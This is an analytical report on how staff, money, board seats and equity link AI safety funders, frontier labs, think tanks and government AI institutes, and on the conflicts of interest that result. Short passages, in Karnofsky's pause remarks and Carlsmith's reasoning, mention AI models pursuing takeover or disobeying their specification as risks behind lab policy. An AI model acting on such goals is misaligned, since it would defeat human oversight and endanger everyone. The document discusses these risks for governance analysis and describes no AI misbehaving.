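# Staff movement between AI safety funders, frontier labs, think tanks and government AI safety institutes

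## The organisations, the kinds of move, and the readings to be tested

People who work on AI safety move between the philanthropies that fund the field, the companies that train the most capable AI models, the think tanks that write about AI policy, and the government bodies that test the models. Since about 2017, a fairly small group of people has filled many of the posts in all four. Some moved once, from a company to a ministry or the reverse. Others held two posts at once, as when someone who worked for a grant-maker joined the board of an organisation the grant-maker had just funded. Critics argue that these moves have given private funders and companies influence over public decisions. Defenders answer that very few people understood the models, and that governments had to hire from among them.

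### Who pays, and who decides what

Open Philanthropy has been the main funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then the couple had given over $4 billion through it, to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animals (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors supplied a little over $100 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's staff decide which organisations and people get grants, so a programme officer there can have more effect on who works in the field than any employer.

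Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and each decides what to train and when to release it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and now gets its money from customers and investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives the target valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round as $1.25 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by researchers who left OpenAI. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company and matters here mostly as a place that staff came from.

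Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the stockholders' returns. Unusually, outsiders elect most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" elects a majority of the directors, four of the seven by the count in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. A trustee therefore has a say over the company that almost none of its employees has.

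The think tanks depend on the same philanthropic money to very different degrees. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, advises on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly its whole budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of a research group at Oxford, publishes research on AI policy and trains newcomers through fellowships. Open Philanthropy is among its main funders. RAND, which is much older and larger, has worked for the US military since the 1940s. Its money comes mainly from federal contracts, but Open Philanthropy has also given it grants for work on AI. CSET, GovAI and RAND decide only what to study and what to recommend.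 The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funds, does little research of its own. It picks fellows and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The last two organisations are government bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, and it became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI throughout) in February 2025. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, receives £66 million a year in public funding, and tests leading models before and after release. Its list of senior staff includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the intelligence agency GCHQ and technology investing.

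The American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) saw as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In the autumn of 2026, after President Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, which it does through voluntary agreements with companies.

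Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the absence of regulatory powers among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes. Their staff decide which dangers to test for, how hard to look, what to publish and what to tell ministers. Any bias would have to appear in those choices, most of which leave little public trace.

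### Why one small group filled so many posts

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, probably only hundreds of people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI. Governments then wanted to hire such people at the same time. Britain announced an institute seven months after announcing a taskforce, and the United States announced its own institute in the same month. Araujo and colleagues counted dozens of researchers at the British body a year later, and about a dozen staff at the American one. Someone who could run a dangerous-capability test on a large model in 2023 had usually learned how at a frontier lab or a nonprofit close to one, because almost nobody else had access to the models.

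Reliance on one funder narrowed the pool further. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says that it "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. That is the funder's own account of its success, but the size of its grants makes it plausible. Its grants to CSET over three years came to nearly ten times the American institute's annual budget. For a young researcher who wanted to work on AI risk outside a company in, say, 2019, most salaries came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy.

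On its own, a shared employer or funder is therefore weak evidence of anything. A government that chose at random from the qualified people in 2023 would probably have hired several with an Open Philanthropy grant in their past. Diagrams of who once worked with whom cannot show whether the ties came from a plan or from a shortage of qualified people. The details of each tie are more useful, above all who was paying whom at the time of a decision.

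### The ties, and the interest each one creates

A conflict of interest is a private interest, such as equity, a family tie or a hoped-for job, that could bias someone's official judgement. Saying that an official has a conflict, even a serious one, does not accuse them of behaving badly. Three common remedies are recusal (staying out of particular decisions), divestment (selling or giving away a financial holding) and a cooling-off period (a set time after leaving office during which the rules bar certain jobs or contacts). US law, for example, bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year after they leave.

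| Tie | The interest it can create | What usually reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | Loyalty to a past employer, or hope of the next post | Recusal from that employer's affairs; a cooling-off period |
| Loan of staff | The person expects to return to the lender | Recusal from matters that affect the lender |
| Sponsored fellowship | A sponsor chooses the person, pays, and may help with the next job | Disclosure of the sponsor; pay from the host instead |
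| Board or trustee seat | A duty to one organisation, often beside a job at another | Recusal from votes; resignation |
| Advisory post | Standing, access and sometimes a fee, beside a main job elsewhere | Disclosure; unpaid terms |
| Equity | Personal gain whenever the company's value rises | Divestment |
| Family tie | Gain or loss through a relative's job or shares | Recusal; divestment by the relative |

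Loans of staff to the US government usually run through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a federal agency borrow an employee of a university or nonprofit for a limited time (an IPA assignment). In one assignment from CSET to the White House, which the Washington Examiner traced through official documents, Georgetown kept paying the salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. In a sponsored fellowship, by contrast, the sponsor pays for the work itself. The person on the IPA assignment did still have a job to return to, at a centre that one funder almost wholly supported.

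American conflict-of-interest law deals with only part of this. The main criminal statute covers the finances of an official, the official's spouse and minor children, and any organisation that employs the official or is negotiating to do so. It does not mention that organisation's donors. An official on loan from a think tank can therefore obey every rule without resolving the critics' complaint, which is about the think tank's funder.

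Staff can keep equity in a lab after they leave it. The Paypers expects Anthropic's listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees, and some former employees now work elsewhere in the field. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders face limits on selling for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders for up to 365, though employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Someone who left Anthropic for a government post that winter might want to divest fully and be unable to. The conflict of interest would then have to be managed through recusal.

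Giving shares away can also leave a financial interest in place. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He gave up the personal gain, but the charity still gains or loses with Anthropic's valuation for as long as it keeps the shares.

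A person's job and shares also give their relatives an interest in the organisation. Securities disclosure already treats a couple almost as one holder. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the stake reported for Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, includes options and stock units that belong to her husband.

When such ties add up, two wider terms may apply. The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between government and the organisations it oversees. Regulatory capture is the steady shift of public decisions toward the interests of those being regulated. The term fits the AI institutes awkwardly, since they don't regulate anyone, but it could apply to their choice of tests, or to export rules and legislation that former colleagues help to draft. Cultural capture is a form of regulatory capture in which the shift comes from shared outlook, status and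 friendship rather than traded favours.

### Three readings and what each predicts

The first reading is that conflicts of interest drive what these people do. If so, their decisions should favour a past or hoped-for employer, for instance through a test that leaves out an awkward question or advice that burdens the employer's rivals. The bias should be greater in someone with unsold shares than in someone who left without any, and it should shrink after recusal or divestment. Senator Ted Cruz made a charge of this kind in 2024, when he wrote to federal agencies of "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

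One reading is that shared assumptions explain the pattern. These are beliefs about AI risk and policy that people in the network hold in common and seldom argue for, and they could produce agreement even among people with no financial or career stake. If this reading is right, people with no shares and no job in prospect should take the same positions as people who have both, and should keep to them when the result costs the companies money. Agreement should be widest on matters the group regards as settled, such as which dangers deserve testing, and newcomers from outside should find those matters the hardest to reopen.

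If the moves mainly transfer scarce expertise, they should improve the work. Institutes with staff from the labs should find faults that other testers miss, and some of those findings should embarrass the staff's former employers. Araujo and colleagues report a criticism that combines this reading with the conflict reading, which is that the institutes' close relationship with industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality.

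Findings that embarrass a lab are good evidence against favouritism, but they have limits. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the two companies compete, so a result that hurts a former employer may please a prospective one. More seriously, a report that a lab's model is dangerous embarrasses the lab but also confirms what people in AI safety already believed. It is therefore evidence against the conflict reading, but almost no evidence about whether expertise or shared assumptions produced it. A finding that some feared danger is smaller than the network had supposed would distinguish those two explanations much better.

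All three readings can be true of one person and one decision. Ben Buchanan, the academic in the CSET loan described above, helped to design the Biden administration's limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. A critic can note that limits on Chinese developers help Anthropic, in which CSET's main donor had invested. But they help every other American lab just as much, so they would be a poor way to reward one. Agreement on China policy among people who had read and written the same papers would also explain these facts, as would the skill of someone who had studied the subject for years. Buchanan says that he kept scrupulously to the law and the ethics rules, and that his only superiors were the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself cautions that ties to CSET do not mean that the centre or its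 donors dictated anyone's views.

Donors often back people who already agree with them, and from outside this selection looks just like influence. A funder who pays a hundred researchers and finds that they share its opinions may have changed a hundred minds or none. The consequences for policy could be much the same either way, since grants determine who can afford to spend years on a subject and who is available to advise a ministry. The judgement about the individuals is quite different, because under selection nobody changed their views to suit a funder, and recusal would remove a person without removing the view. Telling selection from influence takes dated evidence, chiefly what people wrote before they got the grant or job and what happened to similar people who never got one. Many of those who moved published early, so their earlier opinions are public, but the lists of rejected applicants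 are not.

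## Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board, 2017 to 2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the organisation's work on safety and governance. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. While questioning him about the board's removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a lawyer for OpenAI asked about Karnofsky, his marriage and Open Philanthropy.

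### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant because it was large and unusually structured. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that did leading research, employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly seemed to qualify. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), press for close study of future policy problems, and help connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, one of which Open Philanthropy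 also funded.

Some outsiders found this purchase strange. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, considered whether Open Philanthropy had $30 million to spend on AI and no other organisation able to absorb it. He rejected that explanation because it would contradict the funder's statement that the benefits would come mainly from the partnership. Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by arguing that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

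Open Philanthropy and OpenAI agreed on much before the grant. Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it. On openness, OpenAI's founders had at first stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy chose a grantee that shared its views than that it changed OpenAI's views, though staff of the two organisations already knew each other, and their conversations may have had some influence before the grant.

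### What the disclosure left out

Open Philanthropy disclosed near the end of its explanation that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisory posts raise a harder problem than the shared house. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also said it had discussed the grant with its technical advisers, but not which ones. If they included Amodei or Christiano, OpenAI employees helped judge whether their employer deserved $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed that conflicts of interest existed, but did not say whether Karnofsky had recused himself from any part of the decision or how much weight its staff had given to the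 ties.

In Open Philanthropy's defence, the field was so small that a funder that refused advice from anyone with a stake would have had little advice. It also spoke to other laboratories and to safety organisations. Open Philanthropy itself published most of what critics know about these ties.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it has generally not published such relationships since August 2017. It also took down most of the older disclosures, saying that some had needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few where the facts were already under public discussion or readers needed them to understand the grant. The timing was unfortunate in the OpenAI case, because the conflict of interest grew after the announcement. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had mentioned Daniela Amodei only as Dario's sister. By 2020, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI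 Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, both siblings held senior roles at OpenAI. One of the directors responsible for overseeing safety and governance now had his partner in management. The other directors presumably knew, and it was their job to deal with the conflict, but Open Philanthropy's new policy did not require it to tell the public.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

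Open Philanthropy had set a fair test for its own grant: whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one after three years. If it carried out the fuller review, it does not seem to have published it, so the best evidence on what the seat achieved is missing. The public events count against the claim that the seat gave Open Philanthropy control of OpenAI. In 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis left the next year. But a director who keeps a subject on the agenda may change many small decisions without any public record, and directors have a duty to keep board business confidential.

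Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the grant sped up a company whose work Open Philanthropy considered dangerous. The effect was probably modest. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, and without the grant OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors sooner.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The three years of the grant were over, and Daniela Amodei, now his wife, was a co-founder of Anthropic. An OpenAI director sees the company's plans and owes it loyalty, but Karnofsky's household stood to gain if Anthropic did well. Recusal could hardly have resolved this conflict, because almost any important matter before OpenAI's board would also have affected Anthropic. Resignation removed the conflict. Karnofsky later went to work at Anthropic, and Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

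In September 2021 OpenAI announced that Helen Toner would join its board, citing her knowledge of AI policy (OpenAI, 2021). Co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then director of strategy at CSET. Unlike Karnofsky, she did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board, since she had left its staff and its grants no longer gave it a seat. However, Open Philanthropy largely funded CSET, which paid her salary.

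Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was the other director critics later grouped with Toner. The public record contains little about how she joined the board and does not show that Open Philanthropy put her there.

### The paper and the removal of Altman

Several directors had left in quick succession by the autumn of 2023, and six remained. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora.

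That October CSET published a paper, co-written by Toner, on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. It criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, as Fortune (2024) noted when reporting her account of the affair. Sutskever testified that he found the paper a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed it with Altman and, at one point at least, supported asking her to leave the board. He had a reasonable case, since directors do not usually praise a competitor in print. But CSET's work is to publish independent analysis, and OpenAI had cited Toner's job there when it appointed her. Her two roles conflicted from the start, and nobody seems to have agreed in advance how she should handle it.

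The dispute then moved from the paper to Altman's conduct. According to Field and Lopatto's (2026) trial notes, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director said she had never suggested it. According to the same notes, the main reason for Altman's removal was that he had not been entirely candid with the board about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund.

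On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner gave her first public account three weeks later, in an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised. She said the decision was about trust, not AI safety, and was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. In testimony in 2026, she traced the dismissal to serious concerns that Sutskever had brought to her and to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that a pattern of lying had spread through the company and produced "a culture of deceit".

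Both women had ties to defend, so evidence from people without those ties counts for more. Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the request of the outside directors, he wrote a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

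These accounts are not fully independent. Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on Murati for several of the episodes and had not checked them with the others involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors did not hear Altman's side before they voted. In court Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that case was about OpenAI's shift from nonprofit to profit-seeking company and did not settle whether the directors had been right.

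The law firm WilmerHale, hired by a special committee of OpenAI's new board in December 2023, gave the nearest thing to a neutral judgement. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OODA Loop (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the old board had acted in good faith.

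OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report, and it released the summary while endorsing Altman's return. OpenAI had little to gain from the finding that the directors who dismissed him had been honest about their reasons, which makes that finding more credible. But the summary does not mention Anthropic, Open Philanthropy or the directors' outside posts. WilmerHale may have looked into them and found nothing, or may not have looked.

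### The approach to Anthropic

The critics' best evidence comes from the weekend after the vote, when OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Sutskever recalled in testimony that both Amodeis joined a call, that Anthropic's side expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and that the idea died quickly. He opposed the merger. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, though he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

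Toner disputes this. In a public reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong to recall the other directors as supporting a merger. At the trial she described a merger as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", which is consistent with her reply because considering a merger is different from supporting one. Her account still conflicts with Sutskever's, and no published record of the call shows which is correct.

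Even by Toner's account, the participants' ties made the call awkward. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was discussing the future of OpenAI with the wife and brother-in-law of Open Philanthropy's best-known leader. Moskovitz still held his early stake in Anthropic and might have gained from a merger that put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever's account of the talks does not mention Moskovitz or anyone from Open Philanthropy, and neither Toner nor McCauley is known to have owned Anthropic shares. But a director with ties like Toner's would ordinarily disclose them and leave the negotiation to a colleague. Nobody has said publicly whether she did either.

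However, Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that the directors sounded out four executives to replace Altman: Amodei, former GitHub chief Nat Friedman, Alex Wang of Scale AI, and Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, who took the job for a few days. If the board had removed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, it would have had less reason to approach the other three. Amodei was also an obvious candidate on merit, since he had held a senior post at OpenAI and was running its closest competitor.

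The vote is even harder to explain through the network. Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes and needed two more, which came from Sutskever and D'Angelo. Neither had worked for Open Philanthropy, though D'Angelo had known Moskovitz since the early days of Facebook. Sutskever had OpenAI shares worth about $5 billion by November 2025. On his lawyer's instruction, he did not say what they were worth in 2023, but a financial interest of that kind would have given him a reason to avoid upsetting the company. That fits his later vote to bring Altman back, but not his first vote to remove him.

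Shared assumptions are harder to rule out. Everyone on that board had accepted a charter that put the mission above the company's survival, and Toner, by Sutskever's account, told the executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with the mission. A director who believes that a company may build something dangerous will tolerate less evasion from its chief executive than one who sees it as an ordinary software firm. Sutskever made this link when he testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. So WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the removal is compatible with the directors' beliefs about safety having set the standard of candour they expected from Altman. Those beliefs were not limited to people with past ties to Open Philanthropy, since Sutskever shared them and OpenAI's founding documents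 had encouraged them.

The case had mixed results as a transfer of expertise. Toner knew AI policy well, but the dispute over ChatGPT shows that OpenAI made little use of her knowledge. The company had chosen her for her understanding of AI's risks, yet she learned of its most important release from social media. Managing a contested dismissal required different skills, and Sutskever testified that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. The directors did not anticipate that employees would side with Altman or that Microsoft would offer to hire them, and within five days they had agreed to take him back. Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. The three directors whom OpenAI added the following March had run the Gates Foundation, overseen Sony's legal affairs and led the grocery-delivery company Instacart, and all three already sat on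 the boards of large companies. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy at the same time.

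## Grantmakers, trustees and relatives at Anthropic

Open Philanthropy got its board seat at OpenAI through a grant, whereas its main donor bought shares in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president and later took a job there, and a senior researcher followed him in 2025. The outside trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board also initially came from the same small circle of charities and AI safety groups.

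### Moskovitz's shares

In early 2021, Dustin Moskovitz invested in an Anthropic funding round that, according to the Washington Examiner, raised $124 million. For about four years afterwards, Moskovitz, the donor behind most AI safety grants, also stood to gain if Anthropic did well. A grant to a group that wanted strict rules for frontier labs might, in principle, have cost him money.

The stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, moved to his charity in 2025. This removed the personal side of the conflict, so a critic can no longer fairly say that he backs a policy to get richer.

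The charity now has the financial interest that Moskovitz had, and it may matter more there. While Moskovitz held the shares himself, the staff who chose grants gained nothing from them. Now a higher share price means more money for the causes they work on. If a programme officer funds a group that tests Claude for dangerous behaviour, or one that campaigns to halt frontier training, the group's success could reduce the money available for later grants.

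By itself, a $500 million stake would not distort much, since it is about an eighth of what the couple had given through Open Philanthropy by late 2025. But the stake has probably grown. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, and it was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price in November 2026, based on The Tech Portal's count of outstanding shares. The current value of the charity's holding depends on when the $500 million estimate was made, how much later rounds diluted the holding, and whether the charity has sold any of it.

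A sale would have ended the interest, as it did for another early investor, FTX. The cryptocurrency exchange, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and has long worried about AI. After FTX collapsed, its estate sold the stake for $884 million in 2024 and used the proceeds to repay customers (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, 2025). Moskovitz's charity could also sell its stake and buy an index fund, although Anthropic may soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100 and end up in that fund too.

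The Washington Examiner did not identify any grant that Open Philanthropy made or refused because of the shares. So far, the stake is only a reason to look closely at the funder's decisions about groups that criticise Anthropic, not evidence that it influenced them.

### Karnofsky and the pause pledge

Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy and represented it on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman reported it the following month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and Anthropic confirmed it. His title was "member of technical staff", which gives little indication of his seniority. He was to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models, and on planning for much more advanced systems.

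He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his wife, Daniela Amodei. This is the usual arrangement for married couples at the same company, and it protects other employees from favouritism, but it does less to address the couple's financial interests. Kaplan is also one of the seven co-founders, who each have one vote in the company through which they control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Financial Express puts Daniela Amodei's reported holding, including her husband's, at about 241 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price before the cost of exercising any options.

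Karnofsky has a conflict of interest because he helps write Anthropic's scaling policy, which is supposed to restrain the company for the public's benefit, sometimes at great cost to shareholders. Employees who own shares in their employer do not usually have such a conflict, since they and the employer both want the company to do well. Recusal could not solve the problem, because almost everything in the policy affects what Anthropic may build and sell.

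Anthropic had pledged in earlier versions of the policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky argued publicly for the rewrite.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Rob Wiblin had asked Karnofsky at what level of capability Anthropic should stop and call on others to do the same. Karnofsky, who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, answered that capability alone would not decide it. However powerful a model was, he saw no good reason to pause if the company had a strong case that the model was not trying to take over the world and would do more good than harm. But if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say, "I don't want to be a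 part of this."

Karnofsky said that in the hard cases, where nobody can tell what goals the model has, the main question is what a pause would accomplish. Governments and rival companies might take the warning seriously, or they might laugh at it and carry on. He would ask Anthropic's policy staff and people who knew the other companies, and he did not think he could draw a line in advance.

This argument is reasonable, since a company that stopped alone might lose its influence over the others and change little. But it replaces a rule with a forecast, made by people who would lose a great deal of money if it favoured stopping. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead will also seldom apply in a close race. By the time of the listing, the same reasoning extended to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the prospectus as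 promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company but to slow down only if the whole industry does.

Karnofsky held this view before he joined Anthropic. In an October 2023 essay, he wrote that he would have the world pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure a partial pause would do good. So it seems more likely that Anthropic hired someone who already doubted the value of stopping alone than that the salary changed his mind. Anthropic shares could still have influenced him, because his wife had been a co-founder since 2021.

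### Why Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and later led its "worldview investigations" team, which studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Open Philanthropy based much of its thinking about AI on the team's reports. Carlsmith left in the autumn of 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to write Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and what it should value. AI developers generally call such a document a model specification.

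Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that Anthropic might be the place where he could do most to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He was not confident of this, but thought it plausible enough to try working there. He had also spent years writing about AI companies from a distance and wanted to see how his ideas about controlling AI would work in practice.

He raised the main objection to the job himself. On a common view, most of the danger of an AI takeover comes from models that disobey their specification, so improving the specification would do little to reduce it. He gave this some weight, but answered that a model could do catastrophic harm while following its instructions, that cases where it is unclear whether a model is obeying might matter a good deal, and that the specification also affects other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

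He then considered reasons someone worried about AI safety might stay away from any lab. One is that the labs do more harm than good by speeding up a race. Carlsmith judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". He did not think the matter decisive, since a person can do useful work inside a harmful organisation. Another is that the world most needs ways to slow or halt AI development, and the companies have strong incentives to resist them. He agreed that such ways are needed, but he also wanted AI safety research to continue, and he thought insiders could help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

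He had less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. Concentration could produce groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field exposed if Anthropic went wrong. He called this a real concern and said that he was "mostly just biting the bullet". His case is evidence that people who share a funder's outlook sometimes join the company despite recognising the costs of clustering.

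Before he accepted, he settled what he could say in public. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally up to date. He expected some friction, and said that if he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

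Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it. He still wrote bluntly that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believed that he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race by itself. Anthropic accepted all this from a new recruit, so it was not trying to silence him, though a well-known writer can negotiate terms that a junior engineer can't.

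Carlsmith had published long reports on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, and the post adds a dated list of his disagreements with the company. Readers can compare both with what he writes over the next few years and see whether the disagreements fade. If they do, readers will not be able to tell whether Anthropic's arguments or his new surroundings caused the change. Carlsmith anticipated this difficulty when he declined to promise that he would learn nothing to bring him closer to his colleagues.

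### Should people who judge a model own shares?

Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough to be comfortable if he quit or if his Anthropic equity lost its value. One reader objected that someone taking a job that involved assessing Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, make sure he would not lose huge sums if he concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee replied that his equity hardly affected his decisions. He did not notice it influencing him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought his friends, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know biased him much more. Another commenter pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word, but did not change his view.

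Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for senior leaders, who have both the most equity and the most influence. He wrote that equity could bias how someone reads the evidence, and that even if it didn't, what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He thought refusing equity would do much to fix both problems, although a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

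But the sum was large, and he did not want to turn it down casually. He could donate much of it. He also wanted to be free to fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children, and he said that not all of these reasons were altruistic. He planned to accept the equity, keep thinking about it, and give it up if his role or the situation changed.

Carlsmith then considered what rule a company should have. Labs could pay everyone in cash, or pay only their safety staff in cash while keeping total pay equal. If they did neither, safety staff could be expected to refuse equity on their own initiative and take a very large pay cut. He thought the drawback was that researchers who cared about both safety and money would drift towards the better-paid work of making models more capable.

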